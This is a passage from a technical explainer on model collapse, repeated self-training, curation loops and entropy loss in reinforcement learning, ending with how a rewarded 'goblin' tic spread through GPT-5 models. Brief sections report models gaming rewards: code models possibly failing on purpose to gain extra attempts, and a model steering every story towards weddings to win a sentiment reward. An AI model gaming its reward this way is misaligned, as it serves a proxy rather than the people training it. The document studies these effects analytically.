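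p∞ = r Σ (1 − r)ᵏ S₍ₖ₊₁₎ₜ₀(p_data), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here t₀ is the stopping time and S smooths the data with noise for the time given in its subscript. With 10% real data, 10% of the final distribution is real data smoothed once, 9% is real data smoothed twice, 8.1% three times, and so on.

Smoothing destroys fine detail first. For two narrow peaks at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formulas imply that the peaks merge after 16 smoothings if the stopping time t₀ is 0.1, but only after 1,559 if it is 0.001. When 10% of the data are real, the average output has been through ten smoothings, so a small stopping time does little harm. Khelifa and colleagues also proved that the error stops compounding if developers reduce the stopping time towards zero over successive rounds. This remedy changes only the procedure and leaves the original data the same.

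*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, analyses errors in learning. When these errors are small, the effect of one made m rounds ago is proportional to (1 − r)²ᵐ, where r is the fraction of the data that is real. After ten rounds, about 12% of the effect remains if 10% of the data are real, and about a millionth if half are. In the paper's example with 10% real data, the samples spread out over 20 generations, so repeated training can damage accuracy without first making the outputs less varied.

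### The experiments that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues tested for model collapse in OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and had it generate the next 64 tokens after every 64-token block of the original text. They trained each later generation of the model on the text generated by the one before. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

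When later generations trained without any original data, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. The damage was minor when each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, but those models also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference. The later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some text that the first model would never have produced. By the fifth generation, one continuation of a passage about medieval church towers had changed subject to translation into more than 100 languages.

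These results don't isolate sampling error. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations and so would reduce variety even with unlimited samples. The prompts came from real articles in every generation, which probably limited the drift. The article's theorems also cover only the narrow case in which each generation trains solely on the latest model's outputs. A misprint obscured this assumption until the *Author Correction* (2025) fixed it.

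Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues reported a similar problem with images in 2023, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. They compared three loops: one replaced the real data with synthetic data, one added synthetic data to a fixed real dataset, and one mixed in new real data each round. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far generated images are from real ones. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the FID of StyleGAN2, an image generator, trained on the FFHQ collection of faces, doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off.

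### Replacing old data or keeping it

Most early studies threw away the old data after each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with accumulating data, where each model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models produced.

They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number from d inputs. Each round has T examples, and random noise with variance σ² enters the answers. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the expected error of the nth model is

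replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If developers replace the data each round, each model keeps all the earlier noise and adds its own, so the error grows linearly with the number of rounds. If they accumulate data instead, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so its noise moves the fitted model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total over all rounds never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the squared error that one round adds when data is replaced.

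Accumulating data also makes the training set larger, which alone might explain the benefit. The researchers therefore considered a third case, in which the latest model writes a new dataset as large as the accumulated one. In this case, the error grows roughly with the logarithm of n. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the error in round 1.

| Round | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulate |
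|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

By round 1,000, only 0.1% of the accumulated data are real, yet the error has risen by 64%. If every round had added real examples instead of synthetic ones, the error would have fallen to about a thousandth of its initial value.

Neural networks mostly followed the same pattern. The researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, starting each round with a new model. Loss on held-out stories rose when they replaced the data, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. Replacing the data with a growing synthetic dataset also harmed the models, but more slowly. Loss rose faster when they sampled at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so this experiment provides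 little evidence about losing the variety of human writing.

Results on other kinds of data were less clear-cut. A diffusion model for the shapes of molecules degraded mostly in the first round of replacement. A variational autoencoder trained on photographs of faces eventually produced essentially one face under replacement. Accumulation prevented this, but the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses while keeping broad differences such as gender. So keeping the original data does not guarantee that a model will keep reproducing the data's rarer features.

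*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is much more pessimistic. It argues that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose someone estimates an average from data that are 90% real, with a variance of 1, and 10% from a flawed model whose average is off by 1. The estimate stays off by about 0.1 however large the dataset becomes. That is a squared error of about 0.01, the same as 100 real examples alone would give, so adding more of the same mixture hardly helps beyond a few hundred examples.

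That is compatible with the bounded error in the table, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether synthetic data make a model worse than real data would.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern the error on real data: it rises catastrophically, rises at all, or rises without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: the variance goes to zero, major clusters merge or vanish, rare data disappear, or the model produces things unlike any real data. Under the last, collapse is a change in how quickly performance improves with more data.

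Alemohammad and colleagues counted the doubled FID in the StyleGAN2 experiment as collapse because the images had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and concluded that collapse had been avoided, because the FID had levelled off. The OPT-125m experiment is just as ambiguous. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity in the 2023 version of that study settled 12.5–50% above the first model's, so the error did not grow without limit. Shumailov and colleagues still called the result collapse, partly because later models wrote text that the original never would.

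*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating model collapse, which keeps errors bounded, from preventing it, which requires later models to be at least as good as the first. It reported that no loop had yet prevented collapse without outside information. In the regression example, accumulating data only mitigates collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked which experiments resemble the pretraining of large models. They assumed that developers keep old data, collect more and get better at filtering it, while the share of available data that is real falls gradually. Under these conditions, they expect models to lose some rare data, but they don't expect catastrophic failure or errors that grow without limit. Schaeffer and a co-author had also worked on the accumulation study, so they were not neutral in the dispute. Still, their argument that total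 replacement does not resemble pretraining is convincing, because existing web data remains available after a model is trained.

### How much new human data is enough

In the accumulation experiments, all the real data arrived at the start. In practice, each new collection of web text contains some new human writing mixed with model outputs, and developers can't reliably tell the two apart. Turgeman and Tirer analysed this case in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (November 2026). Their model fits a bell curve, in any number of dimensions, to all the data collected so far, with no labels showing which examples are real.

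Let rₜ be the real share of the batch added in round t, nₜ the size of that batch, and Nₜ₊₁ the size of the whole dataset afterwards. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the model converges to the true distribution if and only if

Σ rₜ nₜ/Nₜ₊₁ = ∞

Each term is the share of the whole dataset made up of newly added real examples. With batches of equal size, nₜ/Nₜ₊₁ is roughly 1/t, so the sum behaves like Σ rₜ/t. A fixed real share of 1% is enough, because Σ 0.01/t grows without limit. A share that falls as slowly as 1/ln(t + 2) is also enough, but shares of 1/√t and 1/t are not, because their sums stay finite.

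The 1/√t case is surprising because the total number of real examples still grows without limit, so someone who could pick them out would eventually learn the true distribution. But if examples aren't labeled as real or synthetic, the real ones arrive too slowly to correct the synthetic ones already in the dataset. Still, the failure is mild, since the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its value after the first round.

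Convergence may also be too slow to be useful. If the real share r of each batch is more than half, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, as it would with real data alone. If r is below half, it falls in proportion to 1/N²ʳ. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when r is 10%, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when r is 1%. In simulations that started with 20 real examples, the error with 10% real data rose by 25% before it began to fall. Identifying synthetic text is therefore most valuable when most new text is synthetic but a useful amount is still written by humans.

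Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Its FID was always better than at the start when every round included some new real images. Without new real images, the FID never improved, but it stayed bounded. When the synthetic share was large, the improvement stopped after a while, which the theory doesn't predict. The researchers suggest that their simple training method or model may be responsible.

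This result seems to conflict with that of Dohmatob and colleagues, since here a fixed share of synthetic data does no lasting harm. The results probably differ because Turgeman and Tirer's synthetic data come from a model that keeps improving, so the flaws in the data shrink too, whereas a fixed flaw would remain.

### Models that train on one another

Web text contains the outputs of many models, so a developer's own data policy may not be enough to prevent collapse. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each data source to the models that train on it. Each model replaces its training data every round. They say a model collapses if its error becomes unboundedly larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

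Natural data and models that no longer change both count as stable sources. A model collapses if no path leads to it from a stable source, and so does every model downstream of it. In one example, three models train only on one another. A fourth trains on natural data plus the outputs of one of these three, and it also collapses, even if most of its data are natural. The natural data dilute the errors that the fourth model takes in, but those errors keep growing.

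In another example, four models learn directly or indirectly from a frozen model, and none collapses. Adding a single link, so that the frozen model trains on the outputs of one of its students, creates a loop with no stable source. All five models then collapse, including one that also trains on natural data.

These results describe what happens after unlimited rounds of training, and a stable source can still be inaccurate. For example, a frozen model with serious flaws would count as stable, and its students could learn those flaws without collapsing in this sense.

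### Predicting which rare data will disappear

Average measures can miss the loss of rare data. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), Zhang, Du and Luhan trained image generators on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories, and deliberately added noise to some of the synthetic data between training rounds. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share and less typical images had replaced them. The noise had pushed other images into the bag category and moved realistic bags away from its centre.

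They also found a way to forecast such losses without running many complete loops. They trained models for one generation on datasets with different numbers of rare examples and measured how often each model reproduced them. They then used exact probabilities for the counts in each new dataset to calculate what would happen over six rounds. For nine of ten kinds of model for two-dimensional data, the forecast probability of losing the core of a rare group was off by 2.6–5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth kind, whose behavior changed from round to round, the error was 16.4 points.

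The training sets had only 128 examples, so the results don't directly show how large models would behave. The method could still be useful, because it requires developers to specify in advance which rare content they want to keep. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes a concern that collapse may affect marginalised communities and languages with little text earlier and more severely.

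### The same original data with different procedures

The two-output example separates the effect of the procedure from that of the original data. In every row of the table below, the original distribution is an even split between A and B, and no filter or reward favours either. Each round uses 10 new samples unless otherwise noted, and the model fits its data exactly except in the fourth row. The table shows expected values of p(1 − p), which starts at 0.25.

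| Procedure | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all data each round | 0.087 | 0.000007 | 0 |
| Replace, with 10 more samples each round | 0.185 | 0.148 | 0 |
| Replace, doubling the sample each round | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Replace, moving only a tenth of the way to each sample | 0.248 | 0.226 | 0 |
| Keep all earlier samples | 0.213 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
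| Replace, with a tenth of each batch from the original source | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.158 |

The first five rows use no new human data, so their outcomes differ because of step size, sample size and whether old data are kept. Nobody could predict from the original 50–50 split whether the model would keep both outputs. This fits the conclusion of *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the old data. But doubling the sample size each round soon becomes impractical, since the 30th round would need more than five billion samples.

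The result also depends on how often the model draws new samples. If it draws 10 samples once and trains on them for ten rounds, the expected value is 0.225, compared with 0.087 if it draws new samples every round. Fresh samples had the opposite effect on forgetting, where they protected old abilities by staying close to what the current model could already do. Here, each new sample adds noise without giving the model anything useful to learn.

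The last row changes an outside input instead of the learning rule. If a tenth of each batch comes from the original source, then after a model stops producing B, B has a 40% chance of appearing again in the next ten samples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as generally irreversible, which is true of a closed loop that has lost an output completely but not of this case.

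Pretraining on web text most resembles the fifth and sixth rows combined, because developers keep old text and add new human writing. Reinforcement learning and on-policy self-distillation are closer to the fourth row. They usually discard old rollouts, but each step changes the weights only slightly, so the model retains much of what it learned before. Later training normally starts each model from its predecessor's weights. Schaeffer and colleagues dismiss studies that do this because developers don't pretrain large models that way, but that reason doesn't apply to later training.

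Those loops also use far more than ten samples. With 1,000 samples per round and steps of a tenth, sampling noise would lower the expected value of p(1 − p) only from 0.25 to 0.2498 in 100 rounds. A filter that kept A 1.1 times as often as B would lower it to about 0.20 in the same number of rounds. In such loops, even a weak preference in a reward or filter is likely to reduce variety much faster than random sampling.

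## How filtering and reward change the outcome of repeated self-training

In the two-output example without a filter, random drift eventually left only A in half of all runs and only B in the rest. If a filter keeps A 1.1 times as often as B, A's chance of taking over rises to 72% with 10 samples per round and above 99.9% with 100, according to a standard approximation from population genetics. Larger samples weaken random drift but not the filter's effect, so in large training runs the filter usually determines which output survives.

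### Retraining on the outputs people choose

Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB includes only enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from outputs that people selected. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when this selection and retraining repeat.

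In their analysis, each picture x has a reward r(x) that measures its appeal. A user who sees K pictures chooses x with a probability equal to exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K. The next model then fits the chosen pictures exactly. Suppose A and B start out equally common, and exp(r) is 2 for A and 1 for B. After one round, A's share is 58% if users choose between two pictures, 63% if they choose among four, and 67% in the limit of very many. In that limit, the update is

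pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

After t rounds, the probability of x is proportional to p₀(x) exp(t·r(x)), where p₀ is the original model's distribution and r is the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback leads to the same distribution if its KL penalty has a weight of 1/t. So users who pick their favourite outputs are training later models on their preferences, even though nobody has built a reward model. Each round also lowers the equivalent KL weight, so later models are held less closely to the original.

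The average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × Var[exp(r)] / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward among the pictures the first model can produce. The average can never exceed exp(r*), so the increases must shrink to zero, and the variance must shrink with them. Eventually only outputs with a reward of r* remain, in the same proportions to one another as in the first model. The curators get the highest reward available, but they lose every output that is even slightly less appealing. This theory assumes unlimited samples, so it leaves out random drift among the equally good outputs.

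Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In each round, their generator made 50,000 pictures and a simulated curator kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator collapsed onto airplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class. This reward didn't target a particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven.

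Real data can stop the collapse without restoring the original distribution. In the two-output example, with users choosing among very many pictures, A settles at 64% if half of each batch comes from the original even split, at 91% if 10% does, and at 99% if 1% does. Turgeman and Tirer's unfiltered loop could return to the true distribution with only 1% real data, but here the filter pushes the model away from it in every round. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the KL divergence from the real data stays bounded if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of each batch, where K is the number of pictures users see at a time. With four pictures, the limit is a quarter. When they repeated the confidence experiment with two-thirds real data, the classes stayed roughly even, while the reward rose and then levelled off.

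Two later papers relax the assumption that curators are honest and have fixed preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data does not protect the loop from malicious curators. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), users' preferences change in response to the model, so preferences and outputs can drift together. The paper gives developers a method for choosing the real data, and its share of each batch, to influence the outcome the loop converges to.

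### Where new information enters

A filter can improve a model's knowledge only if it carries information that the model lacks or fails to use. A proof checker, a test suite or the rules of chess can supply such information. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts and can't tell which one is right, a checker's verdict on an attempt provides 0.54 bits of information on average. Training the model to fit the correct answers exactly would multiply their probability by eight. But a checker adds information only about what it checks, so a test suite can't show which of two working programs is more readable.

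A model's judgement of its own answer comes from the same weights as the answer, so it adds no outside facts. The judgement can still help if the model recognises mistakes that it sometimes makes. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the model's confidence as the only reward, with no answer key. The reward for each answer is the negative of the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.

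That method should work while confident answers are usually right. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found evidence of this early in training. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lose more entropy are also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy less well. A loop that rewards confidence may therefore make confidence a less reliable sign that an answer is right.

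### Code models that review their own code

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared self-review with outside filters on four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. One outside filter kept programs that Python could compile, and another rejected short or repetitive ones. For self-review, the model wrote 20,000 programs, and the filter kept either the quarter to which the model gave the highest likelihood or the quarter for which it most favoured the label "good" over "bad".

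The table shows the percentage of single attempts that solved problems from two test sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in that order. Each of the last two columns uses the filter of its type that ended with the highest HumanEval+ score.

| Model | Start | No review | Outside filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
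| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model finished far below its starting scores. Song and colleagues conclude that stable self-training needs outside verification, but these results only weakly support that conclusion. Self-review ended with higher HumanEval+ scores than the outside filters for three of the four models. Neither outside filter checked whether a program produced the correct output, so a long program that returned the wrong number could pass both. The study therefore compared self-review only with weak outside checks and did not test a good test suite as a filter.

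By the fifth round, self-review had stopped selecting for code that runs. Only 32.0% of the Qwen programs it chose ran successfully, compared with 33.4% with no review and 89.8% with the compile filter. The paper also reports that the model's scores for its own programs rose while their correctness fell.

Song and colleagues explain how filtering can have no effect. If a reviewer has the same probability κ of accepting anything the model is likely to write, a program that the model writes with probability p makes up a share pκ/κ = p of the filtered data, so the filter changes nothing. They also show when an AI reviewer can safely replace a reliable outside one. Let ε be the largest difference between the two reviewers' acceptance probabilities, and z the share of the model's code that the outside reviewer accepts. The two filtered datasets then differ by at most a share of ε/z. With ε at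 0.02, this limit is 10% when z is 20% and 40% when z is 5%, so the same AI reviewer can do more damage when the model's code is worse.

The training procedure probably also caused much of the decline. Without review, SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score fell from 17.1% to 9.2% in the first round. Its training loss was only about 0.06, which suggests it had nearly memorised its samples. In a separate test, replacing 5% of the data with fresh, verified code did not help. A learning rule that changed the model less might have preserved more ability than any of these filters did.

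### Selection by an environment

In *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights wrote code to free up storage in a network of simulated Linux machines. A filter kept only the attempts that gained usable space. Each round added 4,500 rows of the model's own data and 500 rows of older text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The researchers trained every new version from the original weights, not from the previous version.

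They took three copies of the model through 13 versions each. The copies used the same filter, but after the fifth version they reused different old data:

| Data used for training | Version 1 | Best version | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 5.2 GB | 26.1 GB | 25.6 GB |
| Three latest rounds | 5.7 GB | 18.8 GB | 14.9 GB |
| Three most successful rounds | 7.3 GB | 19.1 GB | 9.5 GB |

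The figures are the average space gained per run in separate tests. Training on the most successful rounds led to a late collapse, which the researchers attribute to mixing incompatible strategies. With one copy per method, chance could also explain some of the difference. Still, an outside filter evidently doesn't guarantee lasting improvement.

All three copies performed better at the end than at the start, unlike the code models in the self-review study. It probably helped that the filter measured success at the task itself, but the human-written text and the return to the original weights may also have helped. Variety still fell, as later versions concentrated on fewer strategies. Scores on HumanEval, a general coding test, dropped only slightly, from 77.6% to between 74.1% and 75.6%.

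In the copy trained on all rounds, the share of programs that worked at the first attempt rose from 11% to 55% by version 3, then fell to zero by version 6 and stayed there. Dodgson and colleagues believe that the models wrote failing code deliberately, to gain extra chances to explore. A simpler explanation is that every step of a successful run received the same credit, and a run with errors and corrections added more rows to the training data than one that worked immediately. Failed first attempts could therefore become more common in the data without being useful. If so, the paper is wrong to claim that its design makes optimising for a proxy impossible.

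### Why entropy falls during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on language models also combines selection with a loss of variety. Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics and code, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy R and entropy H closely followed

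R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the data. If H is in nats, exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. Going from 2 effective choices to 1.5 therefore raises accuracy as much as going from 1.5 to 1. After that, no entropy remains, and the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a.

Entropy falls when training raises the scores of answers that are already common. For a small step, the change in entropy is approximately

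−Cov(log π, change in score)

In the earlier example, the policy gives "14" a probability of 0.6 and "20" a probability of 0.3. If all other answers count as one, its entropy is 1.30 bits. The first GRPO step rewards "14" and lowers the entropy to 1.24 bits. If "20" had been correct, the step would have raised the entropy to 1.34 bits instead. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was mostly positive throughout training, because the models' more likely choices tended to have higher advantages.

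The formula describes training under particular rules and doesn't set a limit for reinforcement learning in general. Cui and colleagues themselves raised performance by changing how the update treats the tokens that contribute most to the covariance.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, selection can only find the best outputs the first model could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a similar limit applies to reinforcement learning on language models. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

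Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 95% and never solves the second. Average pass@1 has risen from 26% to 47.5%, but pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found that RL versions of Qwen and Llama models did better than their base models on mathematics with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. They found the same pattern in other models on code and problems with images. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts.

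Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions the base model had solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's answers, although this test covered only two problems. They cite *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) among studies suggesting that the tendency of RL-trained models to reflect on their work comes from the base model. By contrast, training on answers from a stronger model improved results at every k, which is consistent with the idea that new abilities need outside information.

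Other researchers disagree, arguing that RL can produce abilities missing from the base model. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies as evidence, including one on ProRL, a prolonged training method that takes steps to prevent entropy collapse. On this view, the narrowing comes from particular training methods and isn't inherent in RL.

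Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so whether a solution was "already present" depends on how many attempts are allowed. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the base model gets each one right 6% of the time. It finds the whole solution less than once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time. The ability to solve the problem is new in practice, even though the base model could already produce each step.

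*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) shows that RL can expand the range of problems a model solves. The method finds problems at the edge of the model's ability by repeated sampling, provides guidance from a teacher on them, and then uses RL to consolidate what the model has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings, because the teacher supplies outside information. Their evidence is convincing for the runs they tested, which used models of at most 32 billion weights, but it doesn't show that longer training or richer environments would have the same limit. AlphaZero started from random weights, so RL can clearly go far beyond its starting policy with enough practice.

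### Settings that change what the model sees next

The limits that PPO and GRPO place on each token's probability ratio also affect entropy. With the usual limit of 20%, a rewarded token that starts at 1% stops gaining once it passes 1.2%. A token that starts at 90% never reaches its limit, which would be 108%. The upper limit therefore mainly holds back rare tokens, which lowers entropy. The lower limit stops training from pushing tokens down further once they have fallen by 20%, which protects rare tokens and raises entropy.

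Park and colleagues proved that these limits alone can change entropy, even when rewards are random and so contain no information about which answer is better. Without clipping, small training steps on such rewards don't change entropy on average. The upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, provided that a few tokens hold most of the probability, as in a trained language model. The proof uses a simplified model, but they also report that adjusting the limits controlled entropy in real training and improved pass@k. This is strong evidence that the learning rule can change a model in a consistent direction even when the reward doesn't favor one.

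Cui and colleagues proposed two other changes. Clip-Cov ignores the gradient from a few of the tokens with high covariance, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest. verl's *Recipe* (2025), from the documentation of a training library, gives these average scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Learning rule | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
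| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its choices, was ineffective. One likely reason is that most tokens in a vocabulary are wrong at any given point, so the bonus also encourages useless variety.

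Sampling temperature affects whether a rare solution appears in the training data. Applying a temperature of 1.5 to whole answers would raise a solution's share from 1% to 4.5%, and the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains it from 8% to 31%. But high temperatures produce more bad text and can make training unstable, as in the length-shortening runs.

When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL-trained model until its entropy matched its base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. Lost entropy therefore explains only part of the narrowing. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at large k. The choice of algorithm also made little difference, as the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 was between 42.6 and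 43.9 points for all six algorithms they compared. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although ProRL uses such a penalty to preserve entropy. The effect of a KL penalty on variety probably depends on the other settings and the length of training.

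## How a rewarded habit spread across OpenAI's GPT-5 models

Most published experiments on how rewards change a model's habits use small models. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which run ChatGPT, provide a larger example. They began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traced the habit to a reward for playful writing.

### From GPT-5.1 to the Nerdy personality

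After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming. It has not published absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare.

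A bigger rise came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT lets users pick a personality, which adds instructions to the model's prompt. The "Nerdy" instructions described a playful mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

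Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response elsewhere (26.7 / 0.342).

PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's chart that suggest training contributed to the habit. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default. They fell under Efficient and Professional. Playful instructions could produce some goblin mentions without any special training, but if the Nerdy instructions stayed the same between the two models, they can't explain a 40-fold rise.

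### How OpenAI traced the habit to a reward

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The audit would need at least 21 datasets to give 76.2% (16 out of 21), and if each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more would come up about 1% of the time. So chance is an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answers again would have tested this. OpenAI later found that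 raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, which suggests that the reward favoured a kind of metaphor more than the specific word.

The difference may not matter much for the model's habits, because a method like GRPO would give a mention of a goblin in a witty answer as much credit as the wit.

OpenAI had an easier case to trace some years earlier. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Paul Christiano's team at the company accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored very well, and the model learned to steer every story the team tried towards a wedding party. Once, it ended the story and started a new one about a wedding. That reward applied to every prompt, whereas the Nerdy reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI still had to explain why goblins also appeared without that prompt.

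### Two ways the habit could spread

OpenAI describes a loop with five steps. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a tic. The tic then appears in more rollouts. Developers use model-written rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the resulting model even more likely to produce the tic. That model's rollouts can restart the loop, much as repeated filtering multiplied the odds of the phrase that began in 1% of answers.

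In this account, the habit spreads in two ways. The first is within RL, and it doesn't require saving any text. The same weights handle every prompt, so an update that makes goblins more likely after the Nerdy prompt can make them more likely after other prompts too. The second is through reused rollouts, which can pass the habit to a later model even if that model never trains with the Nerdy reward. If developers left out the Nerdy prompt when they saved those rollouts, the later model would learn to mention goblins without it, just as Constitutional AI teaches a model to follow a principle that is no longer in its prompt. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompt.

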